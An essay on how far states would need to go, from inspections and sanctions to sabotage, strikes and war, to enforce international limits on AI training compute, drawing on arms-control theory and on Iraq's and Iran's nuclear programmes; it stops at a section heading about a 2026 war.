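# How willing states would have to be to use coercion to enforce limits on AI development

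## Enforcement, coercion and credible threats: the basic ideas

An AI development limit is an agreed or imposed ceiling on how far anyone may advance artificial intelligence, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single model. No international treaty sets such a ceiling today, though researchers have drafted possible treaties. Governments that adopted a limit would have to decide what to do about a state that broke it, which is an old problem in arms control. Suppose inspectors discover that a state is several weeks into training a model that exceeds the cap. The other governments can protest, cut off trade, sabotage the data centre or bomb it, but every option has drawbacks for them too. The violator will have started training with some expectation of which option they would choose.

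Fred Iklé (1960), an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. A government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction may cheat even if inspectors are almost certain to notice. The phrase comes from Iklé's follow-up article, which Roberts (2001) re-examined in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé also saw that undoing the damage is too weak a response, because if the injured states merely rebuild the weapons they gave up, the violator ends up no worse off than without an agreement. Enforcers therefore have to show in advance that they will go further and accept burdens of their own, such as higher defence spending and a renewed arms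 race.

### Why compute is the usual thing to limit

Compute means the chips and processing used to train and run AI. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes a typical regime, in which states ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and check that their rivals are doing the same. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours international restraint on AI.

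The case for limiting compute is that it is hard to hide. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make virtually all of the best chips. But running a finished model takes only a small cluster, so an enforcer may be able to find a training run but is much less likely to find every copy of the resulting model.

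This advantage shrinks over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run needs 100,000 chips now, and the number of chips falls in step with the compute, then after two years at the low rate the same result would need about 11,000 chips, which would still take a large industrial site. At the high rate it would need about 28. Inspectors could not find 28 chips by looking for large buildings, which is why Barnett's regime also restricts research into more efficient training.

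### Deterrence and compellence

Coercion means changing what a state does by threatening or imposing penalties, from trade measures to force. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to political scientist Reid Pauly's 2025 book on coercion, gives the small-scale example of a library fining late borrowers. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) traces the modern theory to economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

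In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force. Brute force seizes or destroys a thing whatever its owner wants, while coercion influences the owner's choices. He therefore argues that a threat is most successful when nobody has to carry it out. Bombing a forbidden data centre is brute force against that project, but it also coerces any other government that reconsiders its own plans in response.

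Deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an act, and compellence is a threat meant to make a state stop or undo one. Schelling explains the difference with cars in *The Art of Commitment*. A driver who parks across a road deters oncoming traffic by sitting still, since only the other driver can cause the crash. To make the parked car move, the other driver must be going too fast to stop, and the parked driver must believe this. Compellence also needs a deadline and a clear statement of how much compliance is enough. It can work without violence. In June 1945 French troops occupied a corner of northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman withheld supplies from the French army, which depended on them entirely, until it withdrew.

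States enforcing an AI limit would need to deter forbidden training runs before they start and compel violators to stop runs already under way. Schelling thought compelling was easier when the activity is discrete and well defined, like spy flights. A demand to switch off a computing cluster fits that description. A demand to delete a trained model would be much harder to enforce because, as Barnett points out, nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. After a successful run, even a violator that complied could not prove it. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on threats that take effect before training ends.

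Enforcement may have to rely partly on promises as well as threats. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. Slantchev concludes that in practice threats suit deterrence and promises suit compellence.

### Denial, punishment and credibility

Coercive threats rely on denial or punishment. Denial means making the forbidden project fail, as when an army blocks the route of an invasion. Punishment means harming the violator whether or not the project fails, as when other states threaten sanctions over a conquest they cannot prevent. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, reports that most classic studies rate denial as the more reliable. An aggressor can see forces already in place, but it can convince itself that nobody will carry out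 a risky punishment.

That ranking is less certain for AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on a proposed system of mutual sabotage threats, argues that sabotage would probably slow a training project without ending it, because developers can resume from a saved version. A delay may not do much to deter a government that expects to dominate its rivals if it finishes.

Credibility is how likely the target thinks the enforcers are to carry out their threat, given their means and their will. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, stresses that both have to be visible to the adversary. Will is usually harder to show. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some French people doubted they would defend France. Enforcing an AI limit looks more like the French case, since it means acting abroad, at some risk, against a danger that has not yet arrived.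 Schelling's remedy was for the threatener to give up its own options for backing down, like an army that burns the bridge behind it, but governments dislike doing this.

Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be frightened enough to enforce the same limit on others. This is plausible for the states that wrote the limit, but much less so for states that signed for the trade benefits or under pressure. Roberts found that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. A dangerous AI system might threaten everyone at once, so distance would be less of a reason to ignore a violation, but only for governments that believed in the threat.

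Politicians tend to overestimate how much a record of toughness elsewhere helps deterrence. According to Mazarr, research has largely discredited the idea that a general reputation for resolve decides whether deterrence works. Leaders judge whether a particular opponent would act in the case at hand, and recent dealings with that opponent can affect their judgment.

### Assurance

Assurance is a believable promise that the enforcers will not punish or attack a state that complies. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that standing still is safe. Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A target may doubt the promise if one punishment backs several demands, if it faces several enforcers who do not control each other, or if it fears that a first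 concession will expose more wrongdoing and invite new threats.

South Africa is an example of the first of these. In the 1980s it had a secret nuclear arsenal and was under heavy pressure to end apartheid. Pauly argues from internal government documents that its leaders saw no point in yielding on the bomb, because the sanctions over apartheid would have continued anyway. Enforcement of an AI limit could face the same problem if the enforcers were already sanctioning the violator over a war or a trade dispute. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, an article by the political scientists Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, links the credibility of assurances to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

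Explicit threats have a poor overall record. Pauly collects counts in which US threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the method, and in which the stronger side achieved its compellent aims in 36 per cent of cases. These figures probably make coercion look weaker than it is, because a state already deterred by a standing threat may never receive an explicit one, and so may never be counted.

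### Red lines and breakout time

A red line is an act that the enforcers declare will trigger a response. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, list several acts that could serve as red lines for a nuclear programme, including enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing it. Even close allies have disagreed about which to choose. Hymans and Gratias contrast President Obama's red line against Iran having a nuclear weapon with the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's against Iran having the capability to make one. A line at capability leaves more time to respond, but it also forbids more activity that could be innocent. Some red lines are vague. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote a US envoy who warned of action if Iran's progress got "too close for comfort".

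MIRI sets three tests for a red line: nobody can reach the forbidden result without crossing it, outsiders can monitor it, and the enforcers can state it clearly. A compute cap does fairly well on the last two as long as training needs large sites. A red line based on a model's abilities does worse, because abilities grow gradually and even developers struggle to predict them. Gradual growth also makes salami slicing easier, a series of steps each too small to justify a major response. But enforcers can focus too much on the line itself. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic 2016) criticizes early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb for this, as part of a wider preference for tangible indicators over attention to an adversary's goals.

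Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the first detectable breach to the forbidden result. If a state has promised to enrich uranium only to the level a power reactor uses, its breakout time runs from when inspectors could first notice it enriching further to when it has a bomb. The enforcers have to do everything within that time, including arguing over whether the evidence is good enough.

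### The enforcement ladder

The enforcement ladder is the ordered set of responses to a violation. The examples below all come from outside AI.

| Rung | What the enforcers do | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Demand access to sites and records | On-site inspections under the Antarctic Treaty | Roberts |
| Censure | Publicly accuse the violator | US charges that the Soviet Union and its proxies used chemical and biological weapons | Roberts |
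| Loss of treaty rights | Withhold the benefits of membership | A ban on selling certain chemicals to states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention | Roberts |
| Sanctions | Cut trade, finance or transport | US sanctions on South Africa over apartheid | Pauly |
| Interdiction | Stop shipments on their way | The US naval "quarantine" of Cuba in 1962 | Schelling |
| Covert sabotage | Damage the project without admitting it | Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges | MIRI |
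| Limited strikes | Destroy particular sites | The US bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant | Roberts |
| War | Defeat or occupy the violator | The war that expelled Iraq from Kuwait | Roberts |

Escalating slowly gives the violator chances to back down and lets the enforcers find out whether a mild measure is enough. But it also uses up breakout time. If a forbidden run takes three months and sanctions take a year to hurt, the enforcers must start with stronger measures or accept that they will be too late.

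Milder measures also have weaknesses. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted that world opinion would do much because "memory is so short". Stronger measures are harder to justify with evidence. After the strike in Sudan, Roberts writes, Washington failed to persuade its critics that the plant had been making weapons. It would be at least as hard to prove after a strike that a data centre had been breaking the limits, since the same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one.

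### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against other states. Because the rule covers threats, a government that threatens air strikes to deter AI training has a legal problem even if it never carries them out. Article 2(4) does not stop a government from forbidding its own companies to sell chips, though other treaties might.

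One of the Charter's two main exceptions to the ban on force is action by the Security Council. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations and communications. If it judges these inadequate, Article 42 lets it use armed force, including blockades. Members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The Council could therefore enforce an AI limit against most of the world, but not against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers.

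The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves that right ["if an armed attack occurs"](#) and requires the defender to report to the Council at once.

Lawyers dispute how far this covers pre-emptive force, which is used against an imminent attack. Preventive force, which is used against a danger that may arise later, is harder still to justify under the text. A strike on a training run would almost always be preventive.

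### Five questions for any case

Whether a threat holds a state back depends on how that state would answer five questions. The questions apply equally to a uranium plant and a data centre, and answering them amounts to comparing expected losses with expected gains.

1. How likely is detection in time? Discovery after the breakout time has run out does not count.
2. How likely are the enforcers to act? They may lack the votes, the evidence or the nerve.
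3. How likely is their action to stop the project? A strike can miss, and a sabotaged project can start again.
4. What else would the violator lose? Sanctions, isolation and war damage count here, but only those it could avoid by complying.
5. What does it hope to gain? This includes any disaster that it believes the project would avert.

Mazarr cites research that ranks the challenger's motivation as the most important factor in whether deterrence succeeds, and gives Japan in 1941 as an example. Its leaders believed they faced national ruin if they held back, so they attacked the United States, a stronger country.

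## Iraq, 1981 to 2003: an air strike, inspections, sanctions and an invasion

Between 1981 and 2003, foreign governments used most steps of the enforcement ladder against Iraq. Israel bombed a reactor, the United Nations sent inspectors and cut off trade, and the United States led an invasion. Saddam Hussein, who had ruled Iraq since 1979, wanted nuclear weapons in 1981, but by the time of the invasion he had neither nuclear weapons nor a programme to build them.

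### The strike on Osirak

In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor that became known as Osirak. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the reactor came under safeguards, inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. But Saddam publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic bomb, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

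Israel first tried to stop Iraq's Osirak reactor with measures short of an air strike. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by the former US official Bennett Ramberg, describes failed appeals to France, leaks to the press, a bombing at the French warehouse that held the reactor core, and the assassination of three scientists. None of this stopped the project. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it started running. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

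Twelve days later, according to the UN Security Council's voting record, all fifteen members, including the United States, voted to condemn Israel. In *Resolution 487 (1981)* the Council noted the IAEA's testimony that safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily, called the attack a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no penalty on Israel. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, promised that his successors would order such an attack in similar circumstances.

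### Whether the strike bought time

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed the history of the programme from new Iraqi sources. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced its scientists onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

Before the raid, the nuclear effort had been drifting, and its leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was in detention. Saddam freed Jafar a few months after the raid and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures may be too high, since much of the detailed testimony about the programme comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose co-author came to think he exaggerated.

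Jafar also persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would have revealed Iraq's intentions. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The concealment worked well. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of Pauly's book on coercion, says that Israeli intelligence did not hear of the secret enrichment programme until 1989.

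Defenders of the raid argue that the delay mattered most. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, credits the raid with denying Saddam a bomb during both the Iran-Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War, after which he never had another chance. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett makes this case in the most detail, and Reiter sets out his argument and disputes it. Tamsett argues that without a reactor to make plutonium, Iraq had to enrich uranium, and that it had still not solved the engineering problems by 1991.

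This argument depends on how quickly Osirak could have produced a bomb. A weapon needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, and the reactor's likely output was a matter of dispute:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

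All these estimates assume that nobody would have noticed. Reiter thinks somebody would have, because making enough plutonium for one weapon meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times in front of resident French technicians. France could then have cut off the fuel. Iraq also had unsolved problems with the weapon's design, which would have delayed it whichever material it used.

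Reiter is persuasive about the reactor, but it is harder to know what Saddam would have done after failing to get a bomb from it. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) shows from captured Iraqi records that he wanted nuclear weapons to cancel out Israel's, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war for the territories Israel took in 1967. With that plan, he might eventually have started a secret programme even without the raid. The raid probably brought the decision forward and gave Iraq a reason to put the work where inspectors would not look.

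By 1990 Jafar expected to have enough centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by 1993 or 1994. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 stopped Jafar by leading to a war that Iraq lost.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state with little invested may give up, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild and may try harder. The leading AI states would be in the second group and could rebuild at smaller, better-hidden sites.

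### Resolution 687 and the inspections

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and all material usable in a nuclear weapon. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites and oversee the destruction of the weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. UNSCOM could also choose sites that Iraq had not declared.

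The Council also kept the near-total trade embargo it had imposed four days after the invasion of Kuwait. Under the resolution, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council approved a compensation scheme for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But any permanent member could veto that decision.

In a lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) describes how Iraq prepared its first declaration. The weapons scientists advised disclosing everything, since Iraq could not hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and decided to disclose only what he thought outsiders already knew. Inspectors soon discovered the concealment, when a team under David Kay photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme.

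That summer Kamel changed course and had the remaining weapons destroyed in secret. Inspectors dealt with much of what was left. Ramberg points out that coalition bombing had missed significant parts of the nuclear programme because the planners did not know about them, so inspectors had to find and dismantle them. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* reports that, according to Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, the nerve agents found in storage had lost most of their lethality by 1991.

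### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Kamel's men kept no adequate records of what they destroyed, and no inspectors watched them do it. Inspectors then had to establish exactly what Iraq had once possessed and how quickly it could rebuild, explains Joseph Stieb, a historian at the US Naval War College, in *The Icarus Trap*, his War on the Rocks review of Steve Coll's book *The Achilles Trap*. Iraq could not show whether a missing stock of chemical agent had been destroyed in a desert pit or was still in a warehouse.

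*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how this trapped Iraq. Sanctions would stay if it admitted nothing more, but further admissions would also make relief less likely, because they would prove that its earlier declarations were false. This happened in 1995, when Kamel defected to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq released a large amount of information about its past programmes, including biological weapons, and inspectors and US officials concluded that there must be still more to find.

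Saddam then ordered full cooperation, but many of his subordinates did not obey. Braut-Hegghammer found accounts of ministers pleading with their staff for hours to believe the order was genuine. Some officials hid documents and centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them Iraq had no weapons.

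Pauly thinks this account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, and that the main problem was Iraq's lack of assurance that complying would end the sanctions. President George H. W. Bush had announced that the United States would keep them until Saddam fell, whatever the resolution promised. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complains to his advisers that he has given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He had not given up everything, but the recordings support Pauly's claim that Iraqi leaders took the threats seriously and could see no way to end the punishment. Pauly finds no new evidence for the popular rival theory that Saddam was pretending to have weapons in order to frighten Iran and other enemies.

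The two explanations are compatible. Doubts about relief gave Saddam less reason to cooperate, and disobedient officials made his cooperation look like a trick.

A threat with a clear way out had worked on Saddam before. During the Gulf War, the US secretary of state, James Baker, warned that the United States would seek to eliminate the regime if it used chemical or biological weapons on coalition troops. Iraq did not use them. To comply, it only had to refrain from one act, which the United States could easily have detected.

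The inspections also threatened Saddam personally. According to Stieb, UNSCOM worked more closely with US intelligence in the late 1990s and tried to enter buildings belonging to the organization that protected him. When his guards blocked the way or removed papers, US officials assumed they were hiding weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before several days of US and British air strikes, and Iraq kept inspectors out for nearly four years.

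### The civilian cost of sanctions

Iraq imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the embargo, according to Pauly. The Council exempted medicine from the start and eased the rules on food in 1991, but Iraq still needed export earnings to buy both. The dollar value of its economy fell from $180 billion in 1990 to $20 billion in 1998, though exchange rates probably distort the comparison. Saddam and his circle passed most of the hardship on to ordinary Iraqis.

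Estimates of how many people died under the sanctions vary greatly. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a survey carried out with the Iraqi government in the centre and south of the country. It showed deaths of children under five rising from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the death rate had kept falling as it had earlier. Critics of the sanctions quoted this figure widely.

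The figure was probably wrong. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli of the London School of Economics reviewed the evidence in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 and concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey data. Several large surveys made after Saddam's fall found no comparable rise in child deaths during the 1990s. These findings remove the main support for the claim that sanctions killed half a million children. The embargo still made the country much poorer, and it may have caused suffering that surveys of child deaths do not measure. Any future embargo is likely to raise a similar problem, because the government under pressure controls much of the information about the harm and gains from exaggerating it.

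The Council tried to spare civilians without giving up its leverage through the oil-for-food programme. Resolution 986 of 1995 allowed Iraq to sell up to $1 billion of oil every ninety days, a limit that the Council later raised and then removed. Buyers paid into an account controlled by the UN, which set aside 30 per cent for victims of the invasion of Kuwait and smaller amounts for its own costs, then spent the rest on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq accepted the terms in 1996 and began exporting that December.

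Iraq still chose its own customers and suppliers, and it made many of them pay surcharges or kickbacks. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Saddam's government had collected about $1.8 billion this way, and far more from smuggling outside the programme. The controls also kept out useful goods. Stieb writes that Britain and the United States used their votes on the sanctions committee to stop shipments of insecticide, refrigeration equipment and chlorine because Iraq might have used them to make weapons.

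### The claims of 2002 and 2003

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration made Iraq its next target. A US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One piece of evidence was a set of aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Some agencies disagreed, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the whole nuclear claim. Administration officials also alleged that Iraq had ties to al-Qaeda (Helfont 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*).

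In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". Inspectors returned that month. They found little, even at places the CIA had told them to search, and they disputed the US account of the tubes. Stieb argues that by then the inspectors' findings hardly mattered, because Bush had effectively decided on regime change and wanted the inspections mainly to win support for it. The United States invaded in March 2003, with Britain and other allies.

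After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country for banned weapons. Kay, its first head, told Congress in January 2004 that almost everyone had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. The group's main report, published later that year under his successor Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found only old, abandoned chemical munitions. It also concluded that Saddam intended to rebuild some of his weapons programmes once the sanctions ended, though it found no written plan.

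That last finding complicates the criticism of US policy in the 1990s, because lifting the sanctions was risky if Saddam meant to restart his weapons programs. But Resolution 687 provided for continued monitoring of Iraq's weapons sites after disarmament, so the Security Council could have restored exports and kept the inspectors.

### High willingness and poor detection

Foreign intelligence agencies missed a large Iraqi programme in the 1980s, and in 2002 they reported one that did not exist. The first mistake contributed to the second. After the discoveries of 1991, governments knew how much Iraq could hide, so they no longer found a lack of evidence reassuring. Braut-Hegghammer notes that European and Middle Eastern governments, including some that opposed the war, also suspected Iraq of hiding a programme.

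The United States differed from other states in its willingness to act on that suspicion, and scholars disagree about why it was willing. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the debate, divides them into a security school, which holds that Washington feared Iraqi weapons would reach terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Better detection might have prevented the war if the security school is right, but might not have if the hegemony school is, because the weapons would then have been largely a justification. A powerful state could likewise use an alleged violation of an AI limit to justify attacking a country it already wanted to attack.

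A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the United States invaded Iraq mainly because it expected an Iraqi bomb to cause a large and rapid shift in power. A government that expects such a shift may attack on weak evidence, because waiting for proof seems risky. Governments that believed an AI project could quickly make a rival dominant would be under the same pressure, with even less time to check the evidence.

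The Iraqi case also shows how a state that has complied can fail to prove it. After his capture, Saddam told his American interrogators that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. If a government cancelled a forbidden training run when it heard that inspectors were coming, then wiped the servers and deleted the logs, it would look the same to them as a government that had moved the model somewhere else. It would do better to keep the records and let inspectors watch the shutdown, but that would mean admitting the violation while the enforcers were still deciding how to punish it. Iraq's leaders faced that choice in 1991, with little reason to expect that honest disclosure would end the sanctions.

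## Iran, 2002 to 2026: every step of the ladder used

The enforcers knew far more about Iran than they had about Iraq, where they first missed a weapons programme and later went to war over one that no longer existed. For most of two decades, inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched and to what level, yet foreign governments never found a lasting way to stop the enrichment. They tried referral to the UN Security Council, sanctions, sabotage, a negotiated deal, air strikes and war. The UN sanctions suspended under the deal returned only after the first air strikes.

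### The treaty bargain and how inspectors enforce it

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

Enrichment complicates this bargain because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for the core of a bomb. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon needs about 90. Davenport (2025) points out in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* that the treaty guarantees access to peaceful technology without explicitly mentioning a right to enrich. Iran claims the right anyway, and the United States has at times demanded that it not enrich at all.

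Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure, seal and film it so that they would notice if any disappeared. The IAEA cannot punish a state, but its 35-member Board of Governors can find one in noncompliance and report it to the Security Council, which can impose penalties if no permanent member vetoes them.

### Referral and sanctions, 2002 to 2012

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran let inspectors in and suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it. The IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after the disclosure.

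According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Security Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work. When Iran refused, the Council passed four sanctions resolutions between December 2006 and June 2010. The early ones banned nuclear and missile trade and froze the assets of named people and companies, and the last added limits on arms sales, shipping and banking.

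These steps required little of the enforcers except diplomatic effort, much of which went into softening the texts until Russia and China would accept them. They also achieved little at first. Iran had 164 centrifuges running at Natanz in early 2006 and had installed about 19,000 across its plants by 2013.

The most damaging sanctions came from outside the UN. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States pressed other customers to buy less, which cut Iran's exports by about half. European refiners had to find other suppliers, and European manufacturers lost a market. The pressure probably helped bring Iran to serious talks in 2013, but so did Washington's decision to stop insisting on an end to all enrichment.

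### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had made centrifuges at Natanz run at damaging speeds while the control screens showed nothing wrong. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it. Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges and soon replaced them. Estimates of the delay to its nuclear program range from almost nothing to two years.

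Stuxnet had few consequences for the attackers, since nobody died and Iran did not retaliate openly. But the worm spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, and once Iran knew about it, the same method was unlikely to work again. Secrecy also made Stuxnet a poor form of coercion, because the attackers could not attach a demand to an attack they did not admit, or promise to stop if Iran complied.

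### The 2015 deal and its collapse

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and run about 5,000 centrifuges, with the limits lasting ten to fifteen years. It shipped most of its stock abroad, and its breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year. In return, the enforcers gave up sanctions that had taken them years to assemble.

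The negotiators also found a way around the veto. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. An AI treaty could copy this mechanism, known as snapback. Although China and Russia accepted it for Iran, they and the United States would be much less likely to accept it for themselves.

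The limits held from January 2016 until mid-2019. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the deal in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and the armed groups Iran supported. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, Iran was complying when the United States reimposed sanctions, and it began to accelerate its programme a year later. In 2021 Iran started enriching to 60 per cent. It also shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops that year, so the IAEA could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was building.

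| Date | Highest enrichment | Size of the stock | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, before any limits | 20% | Several tonnes, mostly at 5% or less | Declared enrichment plants |
| 2016 to mid-2019, under the deal | 3.67% | No more than 300 kg | Enrichment plants and centrifuge workshops |
| June 2025, before the strikes | 60% | 440.9 kg at 60%, and more at lower levels | Enrichment plants only |
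| Late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None of the bombed sites |

The US withdrawal damaged assurance more than any other step in this history. Iran had accepted limits and inspectors had confirmed its compliance, but the strongest enforcer punished it anyway. That made any later American offer of relief harder to believe.

### The strikes of June 2025

The Arms Control Association estimated that by mid-2025 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks. Iran would then have needed months to build a crude device and a year or more to build a warhead for a missile. US intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the enrichment plants and would have noticed a move to weapons-grade material.

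On 12 June the IAEA board found Iran in noncompliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, two days before the United States and Iran were due to hold a sixth round of talks. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said of an Iranian bomb: "It could be a year. It could be within months." On that timetable, no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent, so Israel's strike was preventive.

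Over twelve days Israel bombed Natanz, Isfahan and an unfinished reactor, and killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. It had no bomb that could reach Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Fordow had produced 166 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in the previous quarter, compared with 19 kilograms at Natanz. The United States had bombs that could reach it, and on 21 June it dropped twelve of its largest conventional bombs there. It also hit Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, reportedly told senators that the tunnels at Isfahan were too deep to destroy.

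Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout, and some got through Israel's defences. It also attacked a US air base in Qatar, but warned Washington first, and a ceasefire followed. The United States suffered little immediate harm.

Estimates of the delay differed from the start. Davenport reports that a first assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission at "many years". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. Some estimates measure different things. Rebuilding all three sites might take years, but Iran would need only a small hidden plant to finish enriching the uranium it already had.

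Iran's parliament responded with a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received guarantees for the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the snapback, and UN sanctions returned in late September 2025. The Europeans gave up little by doing this, but the sanctions had little effect because US sanctions already blocked much of Iran's trade and Russia and China refused to recognise the UN measures.

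### The war that began on 28 February 2026

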